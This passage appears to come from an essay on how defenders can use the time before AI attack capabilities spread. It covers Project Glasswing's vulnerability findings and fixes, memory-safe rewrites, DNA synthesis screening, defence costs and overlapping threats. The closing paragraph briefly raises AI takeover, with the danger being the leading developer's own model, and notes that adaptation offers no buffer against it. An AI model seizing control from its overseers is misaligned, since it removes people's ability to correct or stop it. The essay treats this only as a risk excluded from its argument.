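Most countries can't choose a permanent lead, but they can reduce their need for one, for example by giving their hospitals backup power. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. It considers training models at the leaders' pace out of reach for countries that start with little, though they can still control how they run and govern AI.

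### What Project Glasswing did with its head start

Project Glasswing is a public test of whether defenders can use a buffer before it runs out. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the project's partners when it launched in April. In June, Anthropic hoped for a permanent advantage for defenders. By August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) said the project had given defenders "a window of time", which is close to Toner's idea.

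Companies that could repair their own software made quick progress. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Customers of a separate product, Claude Security, used a less capable model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

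Open-source software was much slower to improve. It is often maintained by volunteers, who have to check each report, write a repair and make sure the repair breaks nothing else. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked the figures in Anthropic's public ledger through the autumn.

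| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about eight weeks, Anthropic's totals rose by nearly 12,000 possible flaws and 15 fixes. VulnCheck goes too far in calling this "a staggering failure". The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but Anthropic (2026) defines those findings as everything Claude suspected before anyone checked it. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 findings that had reached them, which is a fairer measure but still low.

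The number of fixes is also uncertain. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs while its ledger showed 202. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out repairs that partners such as Cloudflare made to their own code.

Many of the reports were less useful than they looked. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, which transfers data for a huge number of other programs, examined 34 reports and decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. It now lets maintainers request a scan and judge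 the results themselves, which removes Anthropic's review bottleneck by giving these volunteers more work.

VulnCheck linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that the repairs came in time. Both companies have a commercial interest here, since VulnCheck sells information about software flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier responded to the May figures by complaining that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before users have the repair would put them at risk.

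If open models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview could have appeared between August and November 2026. The first head start was therefore ending, or had already ended, while most of the reported open-source flaws were still unfixed. Defenders had used it well where they controlled the code and had paid staff.

Anthropic has since found a way to share its lead more widely without handing over the model. In the products it announced in August, Mythos 5 runs in the background and the user receives only a defined result, such as a suggested repair. This makes misuse harder because the user can't ask for an attack. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, some to help projects repair flaws faster and some to help make software resistant to whole classes of attack.

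### Removing a whole class of flaw

Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program uses a computer's memory. Older languages such as C leave the programmer to manage memory correctly, while memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. A program rewritten in a memory-safe language keeps that protection no matter which model an attacker uses.

The earlier model of flaw-finding shows how much this could help. In a program with 1,000 flaws, an attacker who found 50 could expect to use 25 of them even if the defender found 500. Suppose a rewrite removed 700 of the flaws. Even without a better model, the defender, who can find 500, would then find all 300 that remained, leaving the attacker with none to use.

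There is some practical evidence for this. Google reported in 2024 that memory mistakes had fallen from 76% of the flaws in its Android phone software in 2019 to 24%, mainly because it wrote new code in safer languages, without rewriting most of the old code. But that took about five years, much longer than any lead measured in 2026. Anthropic says Mythos-class models can help rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, so AI may shorten the work. A rewrite can still introduce other kinds of mistakes, and it doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password.

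### Controlling what an attack needs besides AI

Some attacks need scarce materials or services as well as a capable model. Sytsma recommends concentrating on those materials and services, because it may still be possible to control them after the models have spread.

Toner's example is the screening of synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity, and refuse suspicious requests. There are far fewer suppliers than people who could download a model, so the cost of enforcement grows slowly. Screening works poorly if some suppliers don't take part, and cheaper equipment for making DNA could weaken it.

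Such controls also depend on governments. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked less than 15 months after it was signed. Stockpiled masks, disease monitoring and medicines that work against many viruses would help even if someone evaded the screening. (Toner, who isn't a specialist in biology or computer security, presents all these as sketches and not as finished recommendations.)

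Hacking requires fewer inputs of this sort that can be controlled, so cyberdefence has to rely more on the later stages, such as restoring power after an electricity company loses its computers.

### When the buffer is too short

Adaptation fails if defenders adapt too slowly, as the Glasswing figures and the delay in installing updates suggest many do. Cost could become another obstacle. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that if the best AI is expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford to use it on all their systems, while an attacker can afford to use it on one part of them.

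At current prices, this looks affordable for governments, if not for everyone. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's simulated network had a median cost of $168, so testing 10,000 similar networks once would cost about $1.7 million. A single test wouldn't find every weakness, and the owners would have to repair the ones it did find, which would probably be most of the expense.

Several dangers could also arrive together. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and each took two years to defend against, four defence programmes would be running at any time. If one appeared every two months, there would be twelve. With a six-month buffer, each programme would finish 18 months late.

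Defenders would still be in a permanent race. They would no longer have to match the growth of a rival's budget, but they would have to keep starting new programmes for as long as AI kept producing new dangers, and faster progress would mean more programmes at once. They can reduce this burden by choosing defences that work against several threats. For example, a hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared for ransomware, a faulty update and an attack that nobody has invented yet, while a software patch protects it only from the flaw it fixes.

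Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed. She doubts that society would cope if AI advanced so fast that several new kinds of misuse appeared within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict. Even a single threat might leave too little time to adapt. For example, someone could discover a technique that made models people had already downloaded much better at hacking. The danger would be immediate, and nobody could recall the models.

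Toner also excludes AI takeover from the argument. People have often adapted to technologies that put more power in the wrong hands, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. For risks at the frontier, Toner is more open to controls, including chip export restrictions and hardware that could help verify an agreement between the United States and China. An adaptation buffer exists because attackers get a capability later than the leader does, but there is no such delay if the danger is the leader's own model.
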